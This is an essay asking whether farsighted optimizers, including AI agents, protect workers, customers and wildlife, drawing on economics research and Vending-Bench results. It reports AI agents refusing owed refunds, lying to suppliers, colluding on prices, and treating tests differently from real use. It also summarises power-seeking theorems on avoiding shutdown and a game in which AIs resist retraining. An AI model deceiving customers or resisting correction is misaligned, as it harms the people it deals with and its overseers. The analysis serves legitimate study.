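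Agents that can't talk have to guess what the others will do. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of a Qwen model and no communication. When the agents predicted each other's catches and chose the best response, the resource lasted only about a third of the 12 rounds on average, because an agent that expects others to fish heavily has a reason to fish first. When they worked out a fair division from the situation they could all see, it lasted 85 percent of the rounds. Agents with no special instructions did slightly worse than those that predicted, so prediction wasn't simply harmful, but it helped preserve the resource much less than having a reason to expect restraint from the others.

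### Pressure to show results this quarter

Companies compete for investors as well as customers, and the economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 how this could make managers short-sighted even if investors are rational. In his model, managers care about today's share price and can raise current earnings at the expense of later ones in ways that investors can't see. Suppose a company truly earns $100 million but can report $105 million by skipping maintenance, and that skipping it will cost the company $8 million next year. Investors expect every company to do this, so they read $105 million as $100 million. A company that kept up its maintenance would report $100 million, and investors would take its true earnings to be $95 million.

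Investors aren't fooled, and companies are worse off than if nobody inflated earnings. Yet a manager who stops alone sees the share price fall. Better forecasts or more rational investors wouldn't fix this, but letting investors see the maintenance would help. An AI system told to maximize today's share price would be in the same position with workers' health, which investors can rarely observe.

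Many managers say they would sacrifice long-term value to meet short-term targets. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper. To meet an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to claim they would do this if they wouldn't.

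John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared American companies listed on the stock market with private ones of similar size in the same industries, and found that the listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits Stein's explanation. But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in other ways. A later study of tax returns by Naomi Feldman and colleagues found that listed companies invested more than private ones in research and development.

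Stock market investors will sometimes wait for profits. Amazon made little or no profit for years while its share price rose, because investors believed that its spending would produce profits later. They could see its sales growing in the meantime, whereas spending to prevent a back injury in five years' time produces no comparable early evidence that it is working.

### Training models to win an audience

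Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested a more direct form of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. Pairs of language-model agents wrote competing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and simulated audience members chose between the two versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In one sales test, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. In an election test, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The models had been instructed to stick to the facts.

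But the audience chose immediately and never found out whether a product matched its description. The training didn't penalize a later loss of trust, and the same was true of the shopping chatbots that customers rated straight after a conversation. *Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that competition for quick approval makes models less honest, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same audience came back a month later and remembered being misled.

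Many real contests resemble the one in the experiment. An election happens once every few years, and someone who buys a mattress may not buy another for a decade. Developers often choose between models by comparing answers side by side, which rewards the answer that looks better at the time.

### Why patient owners may end up with the capital

The opposite argument starts from saving. Imagine two investors who each own $1 billion and earn the same return. One spends 5 percent of its wealth each year and the other 10 percent, as investors with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90 would in a simple model. The patient investor's wealth then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 each year relative to the other's:

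| Years | Patient investor's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

For the first twelve years, the impatient investor still spends more and may look like the more successful of the two.

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient people would end up with all the capital, and Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In Becker's model, households earn wages and can save but can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. The rate of return settles at the patient household's discount rate.

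That last result matters for omitted attributes because spending to preserve them has to compete with the return on other investments. If patient owners accumulated so much capital that this return fell to 5 percent, even a system with no special patience would have reason to pay for the refit.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) added foresight to the contest. In their model, investors who disagree about the future bet against each other, so bad forecasts cost them money. In the simplest case, each investor has a survival index:

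ln β − (a penalty for inaccurate beliefs).

The penalty is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the investor's beliefs, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The investor with the highest index ends up with nearly everything, and attitudes to risk make no difference in the long run.

Suppose the economy depends each year on a fair coin. An investor who knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. An investor who thinks heads has a 55 percent chance but has a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of −0.046 and wins. If the second investor put the chance at 60 percent, its index would be −0.061 and it would lose. Patience and accurate forecasts can therefore partly substitute for each other in competition, but an omitted attribute needs enough of both to survive.

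Blume and Easley's result requires *complete markets*, in which investors can trade claims on every possible future event. It can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, an investor who is too optimistic about returns may save more than a well-informed one and eventually drive the well-informed one out of the market. Real markets are far from complete. Nobody can buy insurance against every change in the law or sell a share in the future health of a particular packing crew.

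In the blog post *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most of today's decision-makers discount the future heavily, but that competition will eventually favor those who don't. A fund that reinvested everything and kept to its purpose could outgrow its rivals. So far, funds have not managed this because owners have died, heirs have spent their inheritances, and governments have taxed or restricted long-lived funds. An AI system managing a fund could remove the first two obstacles, since it need not die or want to spend the money on itself. Governments might still object to a fund that came to own most of the economy.

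### What patient winners would spend money on

If Hanson is right, the winners would take good care of anything that earned a sufficient return. But competition would also work against owners who spent money on anything else. Suppose two equally patient investors start with the same wealth, and one gives up an extra 1 percent of its wealth each year to spare workers pain that doesn't affect output. After a century, it owns only 27 percent of their combined wealth, the same share it would own if it had spent that extra 1 percent on itself out of impatience.

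Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* helps distinguish this problem from the fish war. In a fish war or an arms race, every side would prefer that all of them hold back, so they can gain from an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. The harder case is a competitor whose values themselves give it an advantage.

Carlsmith doubts the common reply that agents with good values can always copy whatever strategy works and use what they gain differently at the end. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, which no agent that wanted to use the galaxy would do. They wouldn't want an agreement to stop, because they don't regard the burning as a waste.

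His example is set in the distant future, and he is unsure how likely such agents are or how bad their world would be. He thinks the best futures probably require limits on this kind of competition, but he worries about the power someone would need to enforce them. The more ordinary version for workers and customers today is an owner that reinvests every dollar it can.

### Surviving until the investment pays

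The two sides of the debate disagree partly because one considers the short run and the other the long run. Stein's managers need a good share price today, while Becker's households have unlimited time and can't go bankrupt. A patient company has to survive the short run to benefit from its patience in the long run.

Suppose two contractors each have $10 million in cash. The patient one spends it all on the warehouse refit, while the neglectful one keeps it and starts a price war in which each loses $2 million a year. From the second year, injuries cost the neglectful contractor another $1 million a year, so it runs out of money in the fourth year. The patient contractor has no cash from the start, but if it can borrow about $8 million, it outlasts its rival and takes over the market. If banks won't lend because they don't believe the refit will prevent back injuries, the patient contractor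 fails within months and the neglectful one survives.

With complete markets, a patient company could survive short-term competition by selling part of its future gains to pay today's bills. In practice, patience is safer for a company with large reserves or little competition. The optimistic argument about farsighted AI therefore depends on market power, which is awkward because market power also reduces a company's need to treat its customers well.

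Competition also selects among AI systems faster than among their owners. Patience may take decades to noticeably affect an owner's share of the world's capital, but developers can replace a model within months if another scores better. Short tests could therefore keep selecting models that please people quickly, even while patient owners slowly accumulate wealth. An owner with enough at stake can correct this, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update, but only after noticing the problem.

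Patience can even make a race more intense if the winner keeps its lead. Suppose the leading company in a new market will earn $1 billion a year forever, and that overworking staff and misleading customers would raise a company's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, at an eventual cost of $8 billion in today's money. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the better chance is worth only $3.3 billion, so an impatient company wouldn't do it. At 5 percent it is worth $10 billion, so a patient company would.

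## Attributes that bring no return at any horizon

Suppose the warehouse stands beside a marsh where a rare frog breeds. The frogs add nothing to the warehouse's profit, and nobody would pay to see them. For $10 million, the contractor could drain the marsh and build a loading yard that would raise profit by $1 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the yard isn't worth building, so the frogs survive. At 5 percent, the added profit is worth $20 million, so the contractor drains the marsh.

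These are the same figures as for the warehouse refit, so a contractor patient enough to buy lifting equipment for the packers would also drain the marsh and destroy the frogs. The frogs bring no return, so preserving them is worth nothing to the contractor at any discount rate. Patience affects them only by changing how much the contractor values other uses of the land. Long-lived projects such as dams are worth more to a patient owner, which endangers anything living in the valley that is worthless to that owner. If draining the marsh would later flood the warehouse, a patient contractor might spare the frogs, but only to avoid the flood.

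### When a better forecast removes a protection

A farsighted optimizer can't find a return that doesn't exist, but it can discover that a penalty it feared won't occur. Suppose one could save $1 million by releasing a solvent into a river, which would make people downstream ill. It estimates a 10 percent chance that someone could trace the illness to the company, which would then lose $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the optimizer pays for proper disposal.

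Now suppose a study of the river would show whether anyone could trace the solvent. There is a 90 percent chance that no one could, in which case the system will release the solvent and save $1 million. The study is therefore worth $900,000 to the system, but it cuts the chance that the people downstream stay safe from 100 percent to 10 percent.

In the refit example, information helped the workers because the system had doubted a link that might be real. More generally, information tends to move an optimizer's estimate of a return towards the true figure. If the true figure is zero, information therefore tends to correct any overestimate that had been protecting someone.

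An optimizer can also test whether an attribute brings a return. A shop that expects 200 complaints a year about $3.50 items could ignore the first one and watch its sales. A patient shop has more to gain from this test than an impatient one, which would ignore the complaint anyway. The patient shop might otherwise have refunded all 200 to protect its sales, so learning that refunds don't affect sales could save it nearly $700 a year.

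### People and species outside the optimizer's accounts

Most people have no dealings with any given company. After the Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution near the ground, many American power companies built taller chimneys. The air around the plants got cleaner, but the wind carried sulfur dioxide to other states and to Canada, where it fell as acid rain. People near a plant could press local regulators to act against it, but someone who fished in an Adirondack lake several states away had much less influence over its profits, however long its owners planned to stay in business.

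The return on health can even be negative for people past working age. An employer that has promised a pension for life saves money when a pensioner dies early. A study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for the tobacco company Philip Morris, which became public in 2001, estimated that smoking had brought the Czech government a net gain of about $147 million in 1999. The benefits it counted included savings on pensions, housing and health care for people who died early. Philip Morris apologized after an outcry. A longer horizon would not necessarily have made smoking look worse for the government's budget, because much of the saving comes from pensions that smokers don't live to collect.

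Many commercial fish gain some protection as they become scarce because they cost more to catch, but species without market value don't. The vaquita, a small porpoise in Mexico's Gulf of California, drowns in nets set for shrimp and fish. Its estimated numbers fell from 567 in 1997 to around ten by the early 2020s. Fishers kill vaquitas without looking for them, so they have no reason to stop when vaquitas become scarce. A patient owner of the target fish might set fewer nets, which would kill fewer vaquitas, but would have no self-interested reason to switch to a safer net that caught less.

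Some harms fall on customers or employees, but nobody can trace them to their source. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. No parent could have noticed a loss that small in one child, let alone shown which refinery's fuel had caused it. Such a harm costs the company nothing unless somebody finds a way to measure it across a whole population.

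A harm that no one can trace today may become traceable later. In 2018, scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer. A year later, researchers using air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An optimizer that foresaw better monitoring, and expected to be around to face the consequences, would have had some reason to avoid the gas. For harms like this one, restraint that seems to bring no return may bring a small one over a longer horizon.

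An attribute can also bring a return because other people care about it. Shoppers who care about hens, for example, pay more for eggs from hens kept outdoors. That return depends on what shoppers believe, and printing a meadow on the carton may cost a producer less than keeping hens in one.

### Farm animals, whose welfare pays only in part

Farm animals are a mixed case, because their owner profits directly from some of their welfare. In *Animal Welfare, Economics and Policy*, a 2004 report for Britain's environment and food ministry, the agricultural economist John McInerney plotted animals' welfare against their output. At low levels of output, better feed, shelter and treatment of disease raise both. After welfare peaks, farmers get more output by crowding the animals or pushing them to grow faster, which lowers welfare. Eventually the animals do so badly that output collapses too.

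An owner who maximizes profit will usually stop somewhere between the peak and the collapse. Suppose a chicken farmer earns $1.20 per bird, minus 3 cents for each bird kept per square meter, because crowded birds grow less and die more often:

| Birds per square meter | Profit per bird | Profit per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.90 | $9.00 |
| 15 | $0.75 | $11.25 |
| 20 | $0.60 | $12.00 |
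| 25 | $0.45 | $11.25 |
| 30 | $0.30 | $9.00 |

A farmer who takes over a shed with 30 birds per square meter will thin them out to 20, which is better for the birds and for profit. If the shed has 10 birds per square meter, the farmer will double the number. The birds would be better off at 15 than at 20, but the extra space would cost the farmer 75 cents per square meter, which the farmer would never earn back.

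Patience makes almost no difference here. Fast-growing meat chickens live for about six weeks, so the effects of crowding reach the farmer quickly. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, money due in six weeks keeps 99 percent of its value, and even at 100 percent a year it keeps 92 percent.

A farmer can weigh the birds, so ignorance isn't the main problem either. In a 2008 study, Toby Knowles and colleagues scored the walking of about 51,000 British chickens at an average age of 40 days. More than a quarter walked poorly, and about 3 percent could hardly walk. A lame chicken can still gain enough weight to be worth selling.

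However, giving the birds slightly more space than is most profitable costs little. Going from 20 birds per square meter to 19 costs the farmer 3 cents, or a quarter of 1 percent of the profit, while going from 11 to 10 costs 57 cents. A law or a buyer could therefore require a little more space than the farmer would choose at very little cost, but the last improvements would be expensive.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

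Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has built a setting where treating customers fairly seems to bring no return. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine over more than 20 million tokens. It mainly tested whether models could stay coherent for that long. Every model lost coherence in some runs, for example by forgetting its orders.

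The second version added customers who demand refunds and suppliers who try to cheat, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay that fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent's instructions state that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance and should do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

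Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as price, season, weather and the day of the week. It doesn't list refunds or past complaints, and the original sales model can't have included them if refund demands arrived only with the second version. The list may be incomplete, but under the published rules a refund costs a few dollars and brings in nothing, even if the simulation runs for ten years.

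A real vending company would face some consequences, because customers could dispute the card payment or complain to whoever owns the site. The simulation is therefore a useful test of how agents treat customers who can't retaliate, but it shows little about other cases.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, promised one customer a $3.50 refund and never sent it, according to Claude World. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them and got a 40 percent discount, so honesty towards suppliers had a negative return in that case.

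Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, yet it made more money than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete to earn the most.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next model, though the model still joined price-fixing agreements. When it refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. In one case it called collusion risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instead written that ethics and integrity mattered more than a short-term gain.

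Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7. It sent fraudulent suppliers roughly thirty times as much money, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty, so its honesty doesn't fully explain the lower earnings.

Some of the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The model also lied to a supplier about a competing offer and proposed fixing prices, though earlier in the same run it had called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an action is than on how easily someone could detect it.

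TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Agents could report problems to the simulated management, but every report got the same automated reply, and nobody intervened. Opus 5 left the complaints unanswered, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, notes that it did not repeat Opus 4.6's false promises of refunds.

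Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 is its single-player score on Andon Labs' own leaderboard, though some press reports, including TechRepublic's, present it as a result from competition with other models. The score was a record at the time. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 ended with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with $3,200.

If both refund totals cover the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol refunded about $109 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance, and Opus 5 refunded $1.42. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore afford to treat customers fairly, but its win doesn't show that doing so was profitable. It may have won through better buying and pricing, and might have won by about $100 more if it had refunded nobody.

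Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about the change for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Rivals could respond, unlike customers, so the absence of any possible penalty can't explain all of this behavior.

### Newer models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September tests of three models. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run it told a new supplier that its current one charged prices it had actually asked for and failed to get, and the new supplier matched them.

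Grok 4.7, from xAI, refused most refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so the lies aren't simply memory lapses.

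| Model | Average balance, single-player | Refunds | Honesty with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Avoided them, once after promising to pay | Lied |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid none | Invented quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Paid all | Quoted true prices |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid $8.54 in six Arena games | Invented quotes |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused | Invented quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most | Lied |

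The one model in this table that paid everyone earned the least, but refunds worth a few hundred dollars can't account for most of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, averaged $15,515, more than any model in the table. Skill at finding cheap suppliers and keeping the machine stocked seems to matter much more than cheating, so a capable agent could treat people decently and still do very well, though nothing in the scoring gives it a reason to treat them that way.

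### Why some agents paid and others didn't

An optimizer that pursued only its balance and understood the published rules would refuse every refund, so refusals are unsurprising from a model told to maximize money. But the instruction can't by itself explain the difference between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 received the same kind of instruction and paid everyone.

The fixed end date doesn't explain much either. If agents were honest only while they had future business to protect, they would deal fairly in January and start cheating near the end of the year. But Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier the invented prices on day 6. Refunds have no known later benefit that could shrink as the end approaches.

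Awareness of being in a simulation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fable 5 gave it as a reason not to pay, and a model that would cheat an imaginary customer might treat a real one properly. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has responded that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models can tell tests from real work as reliably.

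The same awareness can also make a model more cautious. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2's simulated year, run in November. The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled the paper about it. It interpreted customers' complaints as exam questions and a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40 percent more than necessary. It came twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

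Fable 5.2 even recalled that each product in the paper had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. An agent that recognizes the simulation and remembers the sales formula can foresee that an angry customer will have no effect on tomorrow's sales, much as the study of the river could show that nobody would trace the solvent.

This kind of awareness affects other safety tests too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A reviewer examined the model's internal activity and, in 43 percent of the transcripts, found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema objects that the company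 reports how often the awareness occurs but hardly estimates how it changes the model's behavior. Judging by the two Fable models, it could change behavior in either direction.

The remaining possible safeguard is the values a model acquires in training. GPT-5.5's refunds are the best evidence here that an agent can protect people when doing so brings no return, although it may have wrongly believed that refunds would help its sales. Sonnet 4.5 gave an explicitly ethical reason for staying honest, but a model's stated reasons don't always drive its behavior. Opus 4.8's restraint looks less secure, because a model that behaves well to avoid punishment may stop once it learns that nobody will punish it.

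Values from training can also be patchy. Opus 5.5 turned down every cartel but still kept customers' money. Its training may have dealt with collusion specifically without instilling a broader concern for the people it dealt with. If Andon Labs' guess about detectability is right, training may teach models to avoid whatever their graders can catch. Neither self-interest nor training would then prevent harms that nobody traces, since these harms don't reduce the optimizer's returns and graders would not have corrected them.

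Andon Labs could separate what an agent believes from what it values by running the same model under two sets of rules. Under the first, the agent would be told that customers remember how it treats them and buy less after being refused a refund. Under the second, it would be told that refunds never affect sales and that nobody reads the complaints. An agent that paid refunds only under the first set would be serving its customers' interests for the sake of sales. One that paid them under both would have some other reason to treat customers fairly, and only that kind of reason could protect the frogs.

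## Ending dependence on an attribute instead of preserving it

The lifting equipment in the warehouse was a single purchase, but most care for people costs money every year. Suppose that rest breaks and a slower pace keep a packing crew healthy at a cost of $2 million a year forever, starting next year. For a single payment of $30 million, the contractor could instead buy machines that do the crew's work. (To keep the comparison simple, the machines cost as much to run as the crew earns in wages.)

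At a discount rate of 10 percent, the yearly payments are worth $20 million today, so the system keeps the crew and looks after it. At 5 percent they are worth $40 million, so the system buys the machines. The break-even rate is 2/30, or about 6.7 percent. In the refit example, the owner's patience helped the workers because the cost came first and the benefit later. Here the machines are the long-term investment, so a patient owner is willing to buy them and stop relying on the crew.

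If preserving an attribute costs P a year, and a substitute costs K upfront plus m a year to run, the substitute is cheaper when the discount rate r is below (P − m)/K. A substitute that costs as much to run as the attribute costs to preserve is therefore never cheaper.

A very impatient system would do neither. Say that skipping a year's care saves $2 million but reduces output by $2.3 million the year after. The three policies then cost the following in today's money:

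| Discount rate | Neglect the crew | Preserve its health | Replace it | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9.6 million | $10 million | $30 million | Neglect |
| 10% | $20.9 million | $20 million | $30 million | Preserve |
| 5% | $43.8 million | $40 million | $30 million | Replace |

Self-interest protects the crew only at rates between 6.7 and 15 percent, and at no rate once the machines are running.

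Replacement isn't always bad for the thing replaced. A company that learned to make fish oil from algae would stop fishing, and the fish would recover unless somebody found another use for their part of the sea. Former packers would no longer strain their backs at work, but they would lose their wages and whatever influence they had over the contractor. A company that maximizes profit needs customers but may not need their trust. The same arithmetic would apply if the company could spend $30 million making it hard for customers to leave instead of $2 million a year treating them well.

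Expected progress in technology complicates the choice. If the system predicts that the machines will cost only $15 million in three years, its best plan at either 5 or 10 percent is to look after the crew for three years and then replace it. During those years, it would look like a good employer. Amazon's automation plans suggest that large companies face this choice in practice.

### Keeping options open

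An AI system may also depend on the people who supply its electricity, repair its hardware and decide whether to keep running it. The worry is that depending less on others would help with almost any long-term goal, so a farsighted optimizer would tend to seek independence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this worry.

Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that always follows the best possible policy. They ask which action is best for most ways of assigning the rewards. For example, suppose the agent is at a fork. The left path leads straight to room A, and the agent must stay there. The right path leads through an empty corridor to a choice between rooms B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step to the rooms. An agent that maximizes its long-run average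 reward goes to the room with reward 3, which is on the right in four of the six.

A discounting agent may choose differently, because the corridor takes an extra step. Going right is best in only two of the six orders at a discount factor of 0.5, and in none at 0.3.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one room can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two rooms can expect 2/3. They prove that, for most reward functions, policies that maximize average reward tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states. To define "most," they take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action. Since an agent that has been shut down is stuck in a single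 state, most reward functions in this sense favor avoiding shutdown.

Summaries of the paper often overstate how settled the role of patience is. One of its theorems covers every discount factor but requires symmetries that few environments have. The more widely applicable theorem concerns average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of exactly 1. The measure of power changes smoothly near 1, so an action that strictly increases power at 1 also does so for sufficiently patient agents. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best policies for such agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

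The paper also gives some support to the optimistic view. It suggests that an agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Similarly, a contractor that kept its crew after buying the machines would have more options than one that dismissed them. But a system that was sure it would never need the crew again would have no reason to keep that option open.

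Later critics have questioned how much the theorems show about real AI. Alexander Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave more choices open later, but concluded that such biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. However, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results in 2022 to many ways of making decisions that fall short of the best policy.

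Developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, so a count of shuffled goals can't show what a profit-maximizing system would do. Predicting that requires comparing costs, as with the machines. But the theorems suggest that the incentive isn't unique to systems that maximize profit.

### Outcomes that only a capable agent can reach

A weak system may rely on people only because it can't find a way to manage without them. Marklund and colleagues, whose coding agent loosened the safety thresholds of an electricity grid, model what happens as an agent becomes able to reach more outcomes. A designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model has no discount factor.

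Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best result a policy can achieve if it reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, which they expect to be far worse, is the result when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want.

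To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. A capable agent that tried to bring about a particular outcome would have some average chance of success across possible environments, and p is that chance for the outcome where it is highest. If p is small, the designer has to describe many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

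The amount of information the proxy needs depends heavily on p. With D at 49 bits and p at one in a trillion, it would need about 6 terabytes. With p at one in a million, it would need only 6 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues think real cases would require far more than either, since a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and a designer might need millions or billions of them.

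The bound still assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, which ignores any link between lasting profit and healthy workers. But that link holds only while profit requires healthy workers. Once machines pack the parcels, profit can be high with the workers in almost any state of health, so replacing the workers makes the assumption more realistic.

The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, an agent can do better than the first benchmark even with a proxy that contains very little information, if a suitable constraint keeps its behavior close to a harmless starting policy. A warehouse system under such a constraint might change the timing of breaks but couldn't replace the whole crew. Another remedy, which the main theorems don't cover, is to keep correcting the proxy after the agent starts work. The theorems also don't settle what happens with systems that developers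 train and then freeze, because these may not be explicitly optimizing anything once in use.

### Restricting long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose restricting the kind of system that the optimistic argument relies on. They argue that agents planning over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore want governments to forbid developers from building such agents, control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

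One problem with testing is that a trial can end before the system's behavior changes. The system that planned to replace its crew after three years would treat its workers well throughout a two-year trial. It wouldn't have to deceive anyone or even know about the trial, because treating them well would be the cheapest policy for those two years. To predict the change, testers would need to know the system's goal and its forecast of machine prices.

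But the proposal concerns capable agents, not all systems with long horizons. A simple program that compares the cost of a refit with thirty years of injuries can use a very long horizon without being dangerous, because it can only recommend for or against the refit. Such programs could provide much of the foresight that workers need, while people keep making the decisions that affect everything else. A ban on capable long-term planners would be harder to maintain, since owners want results that take years.

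### The case for trading with people

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about farsighted AI, provided the law changes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can reason strategically, and are powerful enough to threaten people but not to defeat them without substantial losses or risk. Today such a system would be a company's property. The company would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system's goals would give it reason to prevent that.

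They model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each "attack" or "ignore" the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, so it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

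A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. It takes value from humans, who might later withdraw the right, and it works only for some payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Under such a right, the AIs would need more than 1,000 to make peace and humans would need more than 3,000, but they would have only 3,999 to share.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each side gains 3 from every such trade, and trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from attacking.

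### How patient the traders must be

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount factor per trade, γ, is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough, because even trading forever is worth only 3/(1 − γ), which is less than 5,000.

How this translates into years depends on how often they trade. With one trade a day, trading forever is worth about 22,400 at a yearly discount rate of 5 percent, and its value falls below 5,000 only when the rate exceeds about 24 percent. With one trade a month, it is worth only 740 at 5 percent. Salib and Goldstein stress that the payoffs are only illustrative, but in their game greater patience always favors peace.

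Patience had the opposite effect on the packing crew because the machines replaced everything the crew had provided. In the game, nothing replaces the trade once an attack ends it. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether an AI could get the same benefits without people.

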